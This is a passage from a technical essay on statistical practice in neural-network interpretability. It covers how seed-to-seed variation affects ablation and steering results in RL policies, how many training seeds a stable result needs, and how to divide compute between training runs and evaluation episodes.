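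The researchers trained 101 networks and grouped the starting positions by where the mouse was relative to the cheese. A straight direction counted as distinguished from the diagonals if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities in one late layer was below the 1st percentile of theirs. They applied this test early in the phase when the policies were already close to optimal, so the agents' behaviour gave little sign of any difference.

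Eighty of the 101 networks (79%) had one or two distinguished directions. Which ones they were varied from seed to seed:

| Position of the mouse relative to the cheese | Distinguished alone | Distinguished with one other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Down | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Left | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Up | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Opposite directions almost never appeared together. One network had up and down, and none had left and right.

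Averaging by direction would almost completely hide this result. Suppose a distinguished direction always scores one unit below the others. The averages over the 101 networks would then be −0.22 for right, −0.20 for down, and −0.30 for left and up. The largest gap between directions is 0.1, a tenth of the one-unit difference within a typical network. Training more networks would only give a more precise estimate of that small gap. A researcher who looked only at these averages might conclude that the networks treat all four directions similarly, which is false for most of them.

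### Comparing within each seed before averaging

Elliott and colleagues avoided this problem by defining a contrast within each network and averaging only the contrasts. They used a second experiment, activation steering:

1. Record a layer's activations. Then reflect the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and record them again.
2. Add a multiple of the difference to the original activations, and find the smallest multiple that stops the network from choosing to move towards the cheese.
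3. Average this threshold over all suitable positions for each straight direction.
4. Within each network, subtract the average threshold of the other directions from that of the distinguished ones.
5. Average the result over networks.

If the distinguished directions had nothing to do with steering, the contrasts would average zero. In the later layers they were clearly positive, and the distinguished directions were harder to steer in about three quarters of the 79 networks that gave usable measurements. In the first layer, the contrasts were small and negative.

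The contrast is meaningful because the labels and the thresholds come from separate measurements. If Elliott and colleagues had labelled whichever direction was hardest to steer in each network, the contrast would have been positive even for pure noise, as happens when selecting the largest of 64 idle units.

The labels depend heavily on the checkpoint. At the end of training, the same test found distinguished directions in only 2 of 97 networks. Yet the directions labelled earlier in training were still harder to steer, by a larger margin than before. The test and steering therefore seem to measure different aspects of the asymmetry, and Elliott and colleagues do not explain why they disagree.

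Averaging by direction would work better for a training recipe that favours one direction. When an extra 20% of episodes started with the mouse to the right of the cheese, right became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 networks. With an extra 30%, this happened in 77.

### Initial weights or experience during training

Since the task has no preferred direction, each network's preference must come from chance. To find out which random draws mattered, Elliott and colleagues retrained two networks, one that strongly distinguished right and one that strongly distinguished left. They retrained each one several times from its original initial weights, changing only the seed that controlled the episodes it experienced. Every rerun distinguished the same direction as the original. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of susceptibilities, networks with the same initial weights were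 0.024 apart on average, and networks with different initial weights were 0.971 apart.

This evidence comes from only two sets of initial weights, both chosen because the preference was strong. Elliott and colleagues also warn against generalizing it. Their grid has only 14,520 possible states, and each update averages over more than 150,000 steps of experience, so luck in individual episodes is unlikely to accumulate. In the Breakout experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, exploration alone produced a substantial spread in scores.

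Even so, the result reveals another form of pseudo-replication. A researcher who fixed the initial weights and varied only the episodes could train ten networks, find the same direction in all ten, and report it as a property of the recipe. The estimated between-seed variance would be close to zero because the initial weights, the most important source of variation, were the same in every run. To support a claim about the recipe, the researcher would need to redraw all of its random elements for each run.

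### Similar scores, different effects

Norton's ablations are among the few that repeat an internal intervention on game-playing policies from several seeds, though the samples are tiny. Removing all the active units lowered the three Pong networks' scores by 35.1, 39.4 and 39.7 points. All three ablated networks scored −21, the lowest possible score in Pong, so the small standard deviation of 2.6 reflects only how well the intact networks played (+14.1, +18.4 and +18.7) and doesn't show that the ablation has a consistent effect. The sample is also selective, since most runs with this recipe failed an early screening.

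In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and pressing "up" all the time earns about 65% of the best possible score. Two of Norton's networks, trained under the same conditions, scored almost the same and had almost the same number of active units:

| Freeway network | Active units | Intact score | Score without the active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Seed 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

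The mean effect is a loss of about 10.5 points, far from the effect in either network. Norton concludes that the units are vestigial in seed 1 and that the policy in seed 4 depends on them. The conclusion about seed 4 may be too strong, because that network scored 22.4, slightly better than intact, when Norton instead removed the active units of the next layer. Seed 4's score of zero may therefore depend on which action the damaged network falls back on, and doesn't necessarily mean that the network lost useful information about the traffic. Two networks are also too few to show how often each result occurs.

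Norton also removed single units from another Pong network, which had only three active units. Removing unit 54 lowered the score from +19.4 to +7.4, although the unit's activation hardly differed between actions. Norton explains that the unit mainly encodes the network's estimate of future reward. But that estimate isn't used to choose actions during a test, so the unit must also affect the policy in another way. This is a real and large per-unit effect in an RL policy, but its variance between seeds is unknown because there is no matching measurement from a second seed.

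If removing a unit has an effect of size D in a share p of networks and no effect in the rest, the mean effect is pD and the standard deviation between seeds is D√(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.5 and D = 20, both equal 10. Adding seeds would narrow the interval around 10, even though no network has an effect of that size. The mean is still useful for estimating the average loss from removing the unit across many newly trained networks, but it is misleading as a description of what the unit does in a typical network.

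### Effects that change sign

The effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in *Why2Speak* came from three training runs of Qwen3-8B, a language model that reads a group conversation, writes out its reasoning and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The researchers cut the reasoning off halfway in one condition and replaced it with neutral filler of the same length in another. The effect is the share of decisions changed by the filler minus the share changed by the cut. A positive value suggests that the content of the first half of the reasoning influences the decision.

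The effect was statistically significant within each of the three runs (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025), but the second and third runs had effects in opposite directions, so a researcher with only one of them would have reported the opposite of a researcher with only the other. The mean across the three runs is +0.029 (95% interval −0.20 to +0.26), so they do not establish an effect of the training recipe in either direction.

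The researchers also trained three models with an extra reward for depending on their reasoning. Their effects were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. On average, this is 0.056 higher than in the three runs without the extra reward, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.055, so the apparent improvement could be due to variation between runs. *Why2Speak* concludes that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards. All six runs began from the same pretrained model, so they may vary less than six models trained from scratch.

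When an effect is positive in some training runs and negative in others, the mean can be near zero even if the individual effects are large. Averaging the absolute values is a poor fix because noise inflates them. A better way to estimate the typical size is to square each measured effect, subtract its squared standard error, average the results and take the square root. For true effects of +10 and −10, this gives about 10, while the mean gives 0. It measures the size of the unit's effect but not its direction, so the signs still need to be reported.

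### Checking for different types of seed

The simplest check is to plot one dot per seed, with an error bar for evaluation noise. In the five-seed example, the network with an effect of 1 has an interval from −1.9 to 3.9, so it may not use the unit at all. The other four average 11.5, and evaluation noise could explain the spread among them. "About 11.5 in four networks and close to zero in one" describes these data better than a mean of 9.4. But this grouping is only a hypothesis, because setting aside the most extreme value always makes the rest look more alike.

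In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) used such a plot for agents that treat a simulated patient. Visiting certain gene sites in a hidden order makes the patient recover, but the agents can also rely on medicine. Fifty ordinary Q-learning agents with no information about the hidden order triggered the recovery in 42.2% of their test episodes overall. The plot of returns showed a dense cluster of poor agents and a broad range of better ones, which cannot be seen from the overall rate. By the end of training, 16 agents triggered the recovery in at most 15% of episodes, while 25 did so in more than half.

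Counting seeds in this way gives a proportion, which needs its own interval. Corazza and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which still works when the sample is small or all the seeds agree. For k of K seeds, with p̂ = k/K and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/2K ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/4K²)] / (1 + z²/K).

For 25 of 50 seeds, the interval is 37% to 63%. For four of five, it is 38% to 96%. For three of three, as in Norton's Pong ablations, it is 44% to 100%, whereas the usual textbook formula would give 100% with no uncertainty.

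Sorting networks into "strong" and "weak" groups by their measured effects creates the same problem as choosing units by their measured effects, so the groups need to be compared on new episodes. If the groups differed only because of noise, their average effects will be about equal on the new episodes.

A real difference between runs may be temporary. Corazza and colleagues also trained 50 deep Q-learning agents that could see their last four observations. Over the final 20 of 501 checkpoints, 39 of these agents dropped at least once from triggering the recovery in 90% or more of episodes to triggering it in 20% or less. At any one checkpoint, such agents could look like two types, although most of them were switching back and forth. Measuring each run at several late checkpoints can distinguish a lasting type from a temporary state, provided each run still counts as one seed.

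The most convincing evidence that the networks fall into distinct types is a second property that predicts which group a network belongs to. For Freeway, an experimenter could record how often each intact policy presses anything other than "up", then check whether the ablation hurts only the policies that do. As with the labels in the steering experiment, the experimenter has to define the groups before looking at the effects those groups are supposed to explain.

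## How many training seeds a stable result needs

The number of training seeds a stable result needs depends on which of three things "stable" means. An experimenter may want to estimate a unit's mean effect precisely, to get the same ranking of units from a fresh set of networks, or to show that the effect occurs in most networks the training recipe produces. Each aim requires a different calculation of the number of seeds.

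### Knowing the mean effect

With K networks, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends t × s/√K on either side, where s is the standard deviation of the measured effect across networks and t depends on K. In units of s, the half-width is:

| Training seeds (K) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Two seeds give little information about the mean effect. If ablating a unit lowers the return by 10 points in one network and 12 in another, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −2 to 24. The interval narrows quickly up to five seeds, partly because the critical t value falls from 12.7 to 2.8. Beyond about ten seeds, its half-width is roughly 2s/√K, where s is the standard deviation across seeds and K is the number of seeds, so halving it takes about four times as many networks.

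Estimating a mean to within h takes about (2s/h)² + 2 networks, where s is the standard deviation across networks. The success rates of Dash's 20 grid-walking agents had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so estimating the mean success rate of that training recipe to within 5 points would take about 29 networks.

### Detecting that the mean is not zero

An experimenter who only needs to know whether the mean effect differs from zero can often manage with fewer seeds. The usual approach is to fix the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the formula for paired data, which suits ablations because each network supplies both the intact and the ablated condition:

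K ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / d², with d = Δ/s.

Here Δ is the true mean effect, α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the z values come from the normal distribution. The ratio d is the standardized effect. For a 5% level and 80% power, the formula reduces to about 8/d². Because it treats s as known, it usually gives about two fewer networks than the exact calculation, which uses the noncentral t distribution.

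The steering test by Elliott and colleagues is a rare chance to apply this to the internals of RL policies. Each of 79 networks supplied one number, the difference in steering threshold between its distinguished directions and the others. Since t = d√K, dividing the published t values by √79 gives the standardized effects:

| Layer | t over 79 seeds | Standardized effect | Seeds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
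| First convolutional block | −2.62 | −0.29 | 93 |
| Second convolutional block | 0.89 | 0.10 | 785 |
| Third convolutional block | 6.11 | 0.69 | 19 |
| First fully connected layer | 6.79 | 0.76 | 16 |
| Second fully connected layer | 6.67 | 0.75 | 16 |

For the last layer, five seeds would have detected the effect only 25% of the time, and ten seeds 56%. The figure of 785 seeds for the second block isn't a sensible target, because the interval for that effect includes zero, and if the true effect is zero, no number of seeds will reveal it.

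These counts refer to usable networks. Only 79 of the 101 networks that Elliott and colleagues trained gave a valid measurement, so getting 16 usable ones means training about 21. Even with 79 seeds, the 95% interval for the standardized effect in the last layer runs from about 0.5 to 1.0, so detecting the effect could take anywhere from 10 seeds (at 1.0) to 34 (at 0.5). Estimating the mean effect in that layer to within a quarter of its size would take about 110.

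The number of seeds required also depends on the training recipe. When Elliott and colleagues started an extra 20% of episodes with the mouse to the right of the cheese, the standardized effect was 2.27 in the networks where right became the only distinguished direction. Without that bias, the comparable effect was 0.57. Four usable networks are enough to detect the larger effect (84% power), but the smaller one needs 27.

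The choice of checkpoint matters just as much. Using directions labelled early in training to predict steering at the end gives a standardized effect of 0.94, which requires 11 seeds. Taking both measurements at the end, with a looser rule for labelling directions, gives an effect of 0.19, which requires about 215 seeds. The recipe and intervention are the same in both cases.

A researcher with a fixed budget can start from the number of networks it allows and calculate the smallest standardized effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. That effect is about 1.7 with five networks, 1.0 with ten and 0.66 with twenty.

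### Why small studies find large effects

With five networks, a result is significant only if the mean is at least 1.24 times the standard deviation. If the true ratio is 0.75, every significant result overstates it by at least 65%. Someone who used such a result to plan a repeat experiment would train at most eight networks when they need 16.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) contains a likely example. It trained a policy with RL on a cube task, using a frozen language model, Gemma 4 31B, as part of the network. In the first network, ablating an attention head the researchers had singled out lowered the success rate by 53.3 percentage points, and ablating a control head lowered it by 16.7, a ratio of 3.2. Over five training seeds, including the original, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to the first network's 3.20. The other four networks averaged about 1.5.

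The chosen head did more damage than the control in all five networks, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039 (0.078 two-sided). The frozen model supplied the same heads every time, so matching them across networks was not a problem. Sharing a frozen model probably also makes the networks more alike than policies trained entirely from scratch, so five seeds may be less adequate for those policies.

### Getting the same ranking of units

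Many interpretability results are rankings, such as a list of the ten units that matter most. An experimenter can check whether a ranking would recur by splitting the seeds in half:

1. Match the units across all K networks and measure every unit's effect in each.
2. Divide the networks at random into two equal groups.
3. Average each unit's effect within each group, and correlate the two lists of averages.
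4. Repeat with many random splits and take the mean correlation.

The result is the split-half reliability. It is too low for the full experiment, because each average uses only half the networks. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If the effects in two single networks correlate at r, then averages over two separate groups of K networks are expected to correlate at

r_K = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

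With r = 0.3, averages over five seeds reach 1.5/2.2 = 0.68. The same formula doubles the size of a group: a split-half correlation of 0.6 becomes 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75 for the full set. Solving for K gives the number of seeds that a target reliability requires:

| Correlation between two single networks | Seeds for reliability 0.8 | Seeds for reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
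| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 |

In McCann's small transformers, the effects of removing each of ten components correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 between pairs of seeds. Averaging over five to nine seeds would raise that correlation to 0.9. Nobody has published the equivalent correlation for the units of an RL policy trained from scratch, so a researcher has to estimate it from a pilot. The formula applies to correlations between the effects themselves and is only approximate for correlations between their ranks.

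Averages from two large studies can correlate almost perfectly with each other but only loosely with the effects in any individual network. The average over K seeds correlates with the effects in one new network at √(r × r_K). With r = 0.3 and 21 seeds, this is √(0.3 × 0.9) = 0.52, and even unlimited seeds would raise it only to 0.55.

The overall correlation can also be high when the order at the top is arbitrary, because a few strong units among many with little or no effect can produce it. In the first *Borrowed Geometry* network, the chosen head ranked fourth of the 32 in its layer. The top four heads lowered success by 60.0, 56.7, 56.7 and 53.3 points, so first and fourth place differ by only two of the 30 episodes run per condition.

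The number of seeds needed to rank two particular units correctly depends on the difference between their effects within each network. If the mean of that difference across networks is half its standard deviation, five seeds give the right order 87% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 11 seeds. If the mean is a quarter of the standard deviation, reaching 95% takes 44 seeds.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an unusually stable ranking of attention heads in a network trained on labelled examples, not by RL. The network classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. The paper zeroed each of the network's 16 heads and found the same six at the top of the ranking in all five training seeds. This agreement is surprising because a head's number should not predict its importance across independently initialized networks. The runs may have shared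 their initial weights, in which case the five seeds show only that the ranking is stable across the other sources of randomness.

### Showing that most networks have the effect

Suppose all K networks show the effect. The lower end of the 95% interval for its prevalence p is the value at which such a clean sweep would happen only 2.5% of the time, so pᴷ = 0.025:

| Seeds, all showing the effect | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
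|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible prevalence | 29% | 48% | 69% | 83% | 93% |

Even if all ten seeds show an effect, nearly a third of the networks trained with the same recipe could therefore lack it. The Wilson interval from the previous section gives higher limits than the exact method for small samples, 44% at three seeds and 57% at five. The Wilson interval has roughly 95% coverage on average, while the exact method guarantees at least 95%. The two limits agree by 50 seeds, where Corazza and colleagues report a Wilson limit of 92.9%.

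To show by this standard that a result holds in more than half of networks, an experimenter needs six seeds that all show the result. Showing that it holds in more than 80% of networks takes 17 such seeds, and more than 90% takes 36. If one seed is an exception, the total number of seeds needed rises to 9 for more than half of networks and to 54 for more than 90%.

The same arithmetic limits the sign test, which checks only whether the effect has the same direction in every network. If each network's direction were a coin toss, all K networks would agree with probability 2/2ᴷ. That probability is 6.25% with five seeds and 3.1% with six, so a two-sided sign test needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level. The five agreeing networks in *Borrowed Geometry* pass only a one-sided test. Using a one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers fixed the expected direction in advance.

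In the steering data, the number of seeds needed depends on whether the claim is about the mean effect or about how many networks show it. The last-layer contrast was positive in 76% of networks. Sixteen seeds are enough to detect the mean effect, but a sign test needs about 30 to show that most networks have a positive contrast. No number of seeds would support the claim that nearly all networks do, because about a quarter don't.

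Each network also has to be classified correctly. If ten networks all have the effect but the test detects it in each one only 80% of the time, all ten will pass in just 11% of experiments. A network that seems to lack the effect may therefore be one that the experimenter tested on too few episodes.

### What studies of returns found

Nearly all the evidence on seed counts in RL concerns the return of the whole policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies, differing only in their seeds, to control a simulated running robot. When they averaged the learning curves in two groups of five, the groups looked like different algorithms (p = 0.0016, from a t-test averaged over the course of training). Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so a single split can show that such a difference is possible but not how often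 it occurs. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a number of seeds and suggested power analysis instead.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, found one only slightly more than 5% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

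Colas and colleagues also compared two algorithm variants using five runs of each. The means were 3,523 and 4,905, but a t-test found no significant difference. From the observed spread, they calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference that large with five runs each and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

Faster simulators have since made larger studies practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, using 20 seeds per combination. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. They don't state how they calculated the intervals, but such a steep fall suggests they used the t distribution. Intervals based on the normal distribution would have narrowed by only about a quarter between two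 and five seeds.

These averages cover tasks with very different half-widths. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. If these are t intervals, the standard deviations between seeds were roughly 7% and 42% of the mean. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results.

On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. With normally distributed data, this should happen only about 3.5% of the time. A likely reason it happened more often is that some runs fail to learn at all, which Tomilin and colleagues observed on the hardest tasks. If 10% of runs fail, 73% of three-seed samples contain no failure and look much too consistent.

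*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) assumes a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds for RL on language models, based on Verma's own runs. With that spread, detecting a 5-point gain between two methods with 80% power takes 16 seeds per method (17 by the exact t calculation), a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 100. With three seeds, the power to detect a 5-point gain is only about 16%, although one caption in the book calls such a gain defensible. The number of seeds needed grows quickly with the spread. If two recipes varied as much as Dash's agents did, detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 600 networks per recipe.

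Verma adds that the standard deviation in the formula must come from separate training runs, not from checkpoints of one run. Fluctuation between checkpoints can still inflate it. Corazza and colleagues found that the returns of deep Q-learning agents varied more across seeds when scored at the final checkpoint alone than when smoothed over late checkpoints. The number of seeds needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so reducing it can save many training runs. Verma reports that a version with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut one requirement from 56 seeds to about 7.

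### Why a count for returns may not suit units

Training pushes successful runs towards similar returns but not similar internals. Norton's two Freeway networks scored almost the same, yet removing the active units barely changed one network's score and reduced the other's to zero.

If the return has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean, three seeds are enough to estimate the mean return to within about 12%. Now suppose half the networks depend equally on a certain unit and the other half don't depend on it at all. The standard deviation of the unit's effect then equals the mean effect, and estimating that mean to within 25% takes about 64 seeds. A researcher who chose three seeds because the learning curves looked consistent would have far too few to estimate the unit's effect this precisely.

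Training choices that leave performance unchanged can also alter how consistent the internals are across seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared attention heads across retrained language models. Training with the optimizer AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads much more stable. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. In later layers, unstable heads had more influence than other heads in the same layer. If policies behave similarly, a seed count that works for one layer or optimizer setting may be too low for another, even when the return is the same.

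Testing many units raises the requirement further. Detecting a standardized effect of 0.75 takes 16 seeds for a single unit chosen in advance, but 37 if the experimenter tests 64 units and applies the Bonferroni correction. Matching errors, which don't affect returns, also raise the requirement.

Measuring a per-unit effect sometimes takes fewer seeds than comparing returns. Comparing two recipes at a standardized difference of 1 takes 17 networks of each, or 34 in total, while measuring a per-unit effect of the same standardized size takes ten networks. Subtracting a network's intact return from its ablated return also removes some of the variation in overall skill. The dominant influence depends on the unit, so the standard deviation has to come from measurements of the per-unit effect.

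### Estimating the standard deviation from a pilot

All the power calculations require s, and the usual way to get it is a pilot study with a few networks. A small pilot estimates s very poorly. For bell-shaped effects, the 95% limits on the true standard deviation, and on the number of seeds the experiment really needs, are:

| Seeds in the pilot | True standard deviation ÷ pilot's estimate | Seeds needed ÷ seeds planned |
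|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

A pilot with three seeds underestimates the standard deviation 63% of the time. In 22% of three-seed pilots, the estimate is less than half the true value, and the experimenter then plans for fewer than a quarter of the seeds needed. An estimate this low occurs in 9% of pilots with five seeds and about 1% of pilots with ten.

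In an example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky five-seed pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, so the planned number of runs drops from 17 to 7. Such estimates were also unstable in their own comparison of two variants, where the standard deviation fell from 1,341 to 1,086 for one and rose from 990 to 1,454 for the other between the five-run and ten-run experiments. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot and more seeds afterwards than the calculation gives. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten.

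An experimenter can allow for the error by planning with a pessimistic value of s. Being 80% sure that this value is not too low requires multiplying the planned number of seeds by 4.5 after a three-seed pilot, 2.4 after five seeds, 1.7 after ten and 1.4 after twenty.

Krishnamachari takes Δ to be the smallest improvement worth caring about. For an ablation, that might be the smallest drop in return that would change the explanation of what the ablated unit does. The pilot's mean is a poor choice for Δ because researchers usually follow up the pilots that found large effects, so it tends to overestimate the true effect.

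Adding networks until the result becomes significant is also unsafe, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Charles Stein's two-stage method avoids this by using only the pilot's standard deviation, s₀, and not its mean, to set the final number of networks. The experimenter chooses a half-width h, looks up t for the pilot's sample size, and trains enough additional networks to bring the total to (t × s₀/h)², rounded up. The mean effect across all the networks, plus or minus h, is then a valid 95% interval if the effects are normally distributed.

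For s₀ = 5 points and h = 2 points, the total number of networks needed is 116 with a pilot of three, 49 with a pilot of five, 32 with ten and 28 with twenty. These totals include the pilot, so training seven extra networks at the start, ten instead of three, is likely to save many more than seven later.

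## Dividing compute between seeds and evaluation

Training runs and test episodes use the same compute budget, so an experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring many networks roughly and measuring a few precisely.

### The best number of episodes per network

Let T be the cost of training one network, and let e be the cost of one round of evaluation, meaning one episode with each unit ablated and one with the network intact. A network that goes through m rounds costs T + me, so a budget B pays for K = B/(T + me) networks. With this K, the variance of a seed-averaged effect becomes

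Var(mean effect) = (σ_B² + σ_E²/m)(T + me) / B.

Raising m shrinks the first bracket by reducing evaluation noise, but it enlarges the second because the budget then pays for fewer networks. After multiplying out, only two terms depend on m: σ_B²em, which grows with m, and σ_E²T/m, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m* = √[(σ_E²/σ_B²) × (T/e)].

This formula doesn't depend on the total compute budget, so extra compute should go toward training more networks, with each one tested for the same number of rounds.

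Suppose training takes as much compute as 100,000 episodes, the experimenter tests 256 units, and σ_E is five times σ_B. One round takes 257 episodes, so m* = 5 × √(100,000/257), or about 99. Training and testing each network then uses the compute of about 125,000 episodes, so a budget of 1.25 million episodes is enough for ten networks.

| Rounds per network (m) | Networks the budget buys | Variance of the mean (σ_B² = 1) | Relative to the best |
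|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 0.287 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 11.1 | 0.135 | 1.08 |
| 99 | 10.0 | 0.126 | 1 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 0.136 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.293 | 2.3 |

Choosing an m that is off from the best value by a factor of two raises the variance by only about 8%, so rough guesses at the two standard deviations are good enough. The variance more than doubles if m is off by a factor of ten.

Having too few networks is worse than having too few episodes, although the two look equally bad in the table. The width of a 95% confidence interval also depends on the t multiplier, which is 4.3 for three networks and 2.3 for ten. The typical half-width is 0.8σ_B with ten networks and 99 rounds, 1.2σ_B with twelve networks and 10 rounds, and 2.5σ_B with three networks and 1,000 rounds.

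At the best m, the variance is

(σ_B√T + σ_E√e)² / B,

which shows where savings would help most. In the example, free evaluation would lower the variance from 0.126 to 0.080. Making training ten times cheaper would lower it to 0.026, because the same budget would then buy about 69 networks with 31 rounds each.

### Expensive training and single networks

If training takes 10 million episodes instead of 100,000, m* rises to about 990, but evaluation adds only 2.5% to the compute used for each network. Using 3,000 rounds instead would reduce the number of networks by only about 5%. The variance of the mean is close to σ_B²/K in both cases.

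Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that most of their results use a single language model per condition because testing a model on many episodes takes much less compute than retraining it. Their main results use 3,000 test decisions per model, which would put the standard error below one percentage point if the decisions were independent, but with one model per condition, that error doesn't include variation between training runs.

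When only one network exists, as with the Minecraft agent VPT, K is fixed at 1, so the formula doesn't apply and all the compute goes into studying that network. Once the evaluation noise is small compared with the effects of interest, extra episodes add little, and the compute is better used for matched controls or more analysis seeds.

### Cheaper training runs

Conventionally, the simulator runs on CPUs and the network on a GPU, so the GPU is often idle until data arrives. Researchers have rewritten many simulators to run entirely on the GPU, usually with JAX, a numerical library that can convert code for one case into code that handles thousands at once. The same technique can train many seeds in parallel. *Jaxnasium* (2026) gives access to 333 such environments from eleven collections.

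The largest speed-ups are in simple environments. *NAVIX* (2024), a rewrite of the MiniGrid gridworlds, trained 2,048 agents for a million steps each in under 50 seconds, while the original took about 240 seconds to train one. These timings imply a nearly 10,000-fold speed-up per agent, although the paper reports more than 200,000-fold. *JaxMARL* (2023) reports a 12,500-fold speed-up from training many seeds together on a small multi-agent task.

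Physics simulators gain less speed. Tomilin and colleagues reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of a conventional robot-safety benchmark, and in two weeks finished experiments that they estimate would otherwise have taken close to a year. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, simulated about 190,000 steps per second, compared with about 110 in conventional setups. They could train a policy in under ten minutes, and used ten runs per setting for their main comparisons.

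Speed comparisons can be unfair to the older software if they ignore that it may also be able to run several seeds at once. *Jaxolotl* (2026) deals with this by recording the shortest time in which each program can produce k trained seeds. It found that the older programs were fastest with two runs at a time.

Faster training does not always lead to more seeds. *JAXtari* (2026), a paper on a set of accelerated Atari-style games, used three seeds per agent. Its main PPO learning curves took about 180 GPU-hours, so ten seeds would have taken about 600.

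An accelerated simulator may also change how policies are trained. Sun and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, running too many environments in parallel worsened the policy because each environment contributed too few steps. So a per-unit effect measured in policies trained on 4,096 parallel environments may not hold for policies trained on one. Some environments also have to be changed to run on an accelerated simulator. For example, the physics engine that Tomilin and colleagues used doesn't support certain types of collision.

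Shrinking the environment or the network reduces training compute even further, but the results may not carry over to the full-sized version, as Shi and colleagues showed by comparing networks with two and 64 dimensions.

Published collections of trained agents reduce T to almost nothing, so the best plan is to use every suitable network and divide the episodes equally among them. However, someone else chose what to vary and what to publish. If the collection leaves out failed runs or includes only the best of several, its networks will vary less than a newly trained set would. The spread among networks that differ in training settings as well as seeds overstates the between-seed variance.

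### Screening units before confirming them

Testing fewer units reduces the number of episodes in each round, but the experimenter must first choose which units to test. With 10 units instead of 256, a round in the example takes 11 episodes, m* rises to about 477, and the variance of the mean falls by 30%.

Gradient estimates score every unit at once, but they can predict measured effects poorly, as in the robot policy *π*0.5. *reward-lens* (2026) found that linear attribution did not predict causal importance in either of two reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during RL.

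Other scores that take little compute can sometimes identify the heads with the largest effects. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that answer without reasoning first when the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, and measured how much attention each head gave that block. About 90% of heads gave it less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model gave it at least 10%. The study also swapped the activity of single heads between the original and RL-trained models, and the heads with the largest effects also attended strongly to the block.

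Adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the short list is a simple way to check a screen. If several of them have large effects, the screen is discarding important units.

A more reliable screen measures real ablation effects in a few networks and confirms a short list in new ones:

1. Train three networks, match their units and measure all 256.
2. Select the ten units with the largest average effects, or use another rule fixed in advance.
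3. Train new networks and measure only those ten.
4. Base the estimates and tests on the new networks alone.

Step 4 requires new networks as well as new episodes. A unit can make the list because it happened to matter unusually much in the three screening networks, and running more episodes on those networks would not correct for this.

In the running example, screening three networks takes about 376,000 episodes, and the rest of the budget is enough for eight confirmation networks. The variance of the mean is then 0.132, slightly higher than the 0.126 from measuring all units in ten networks. The two-stage design can still detect smaller effects, because it tests fewer units and so needs a smaller correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni threshold is about 4.0 standard errors (1.5σ_B) with ten units and eight networks, compared with about 6.0 standard errors (2.1σ_B) with 256 units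 and ten networks.

Screening on few seeds can also miss a unit that only some networks use. If half of all networks use the unit, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of three screening networks will use it.

### Adding seeds in stages

Training networks in batches and testing after each batch saves compute when the effect is large, but the test has to correct for the repeated testing. With normally distributed data of known variance, five equally spaced tests at the 5% level give a false positive about 14% of the time.

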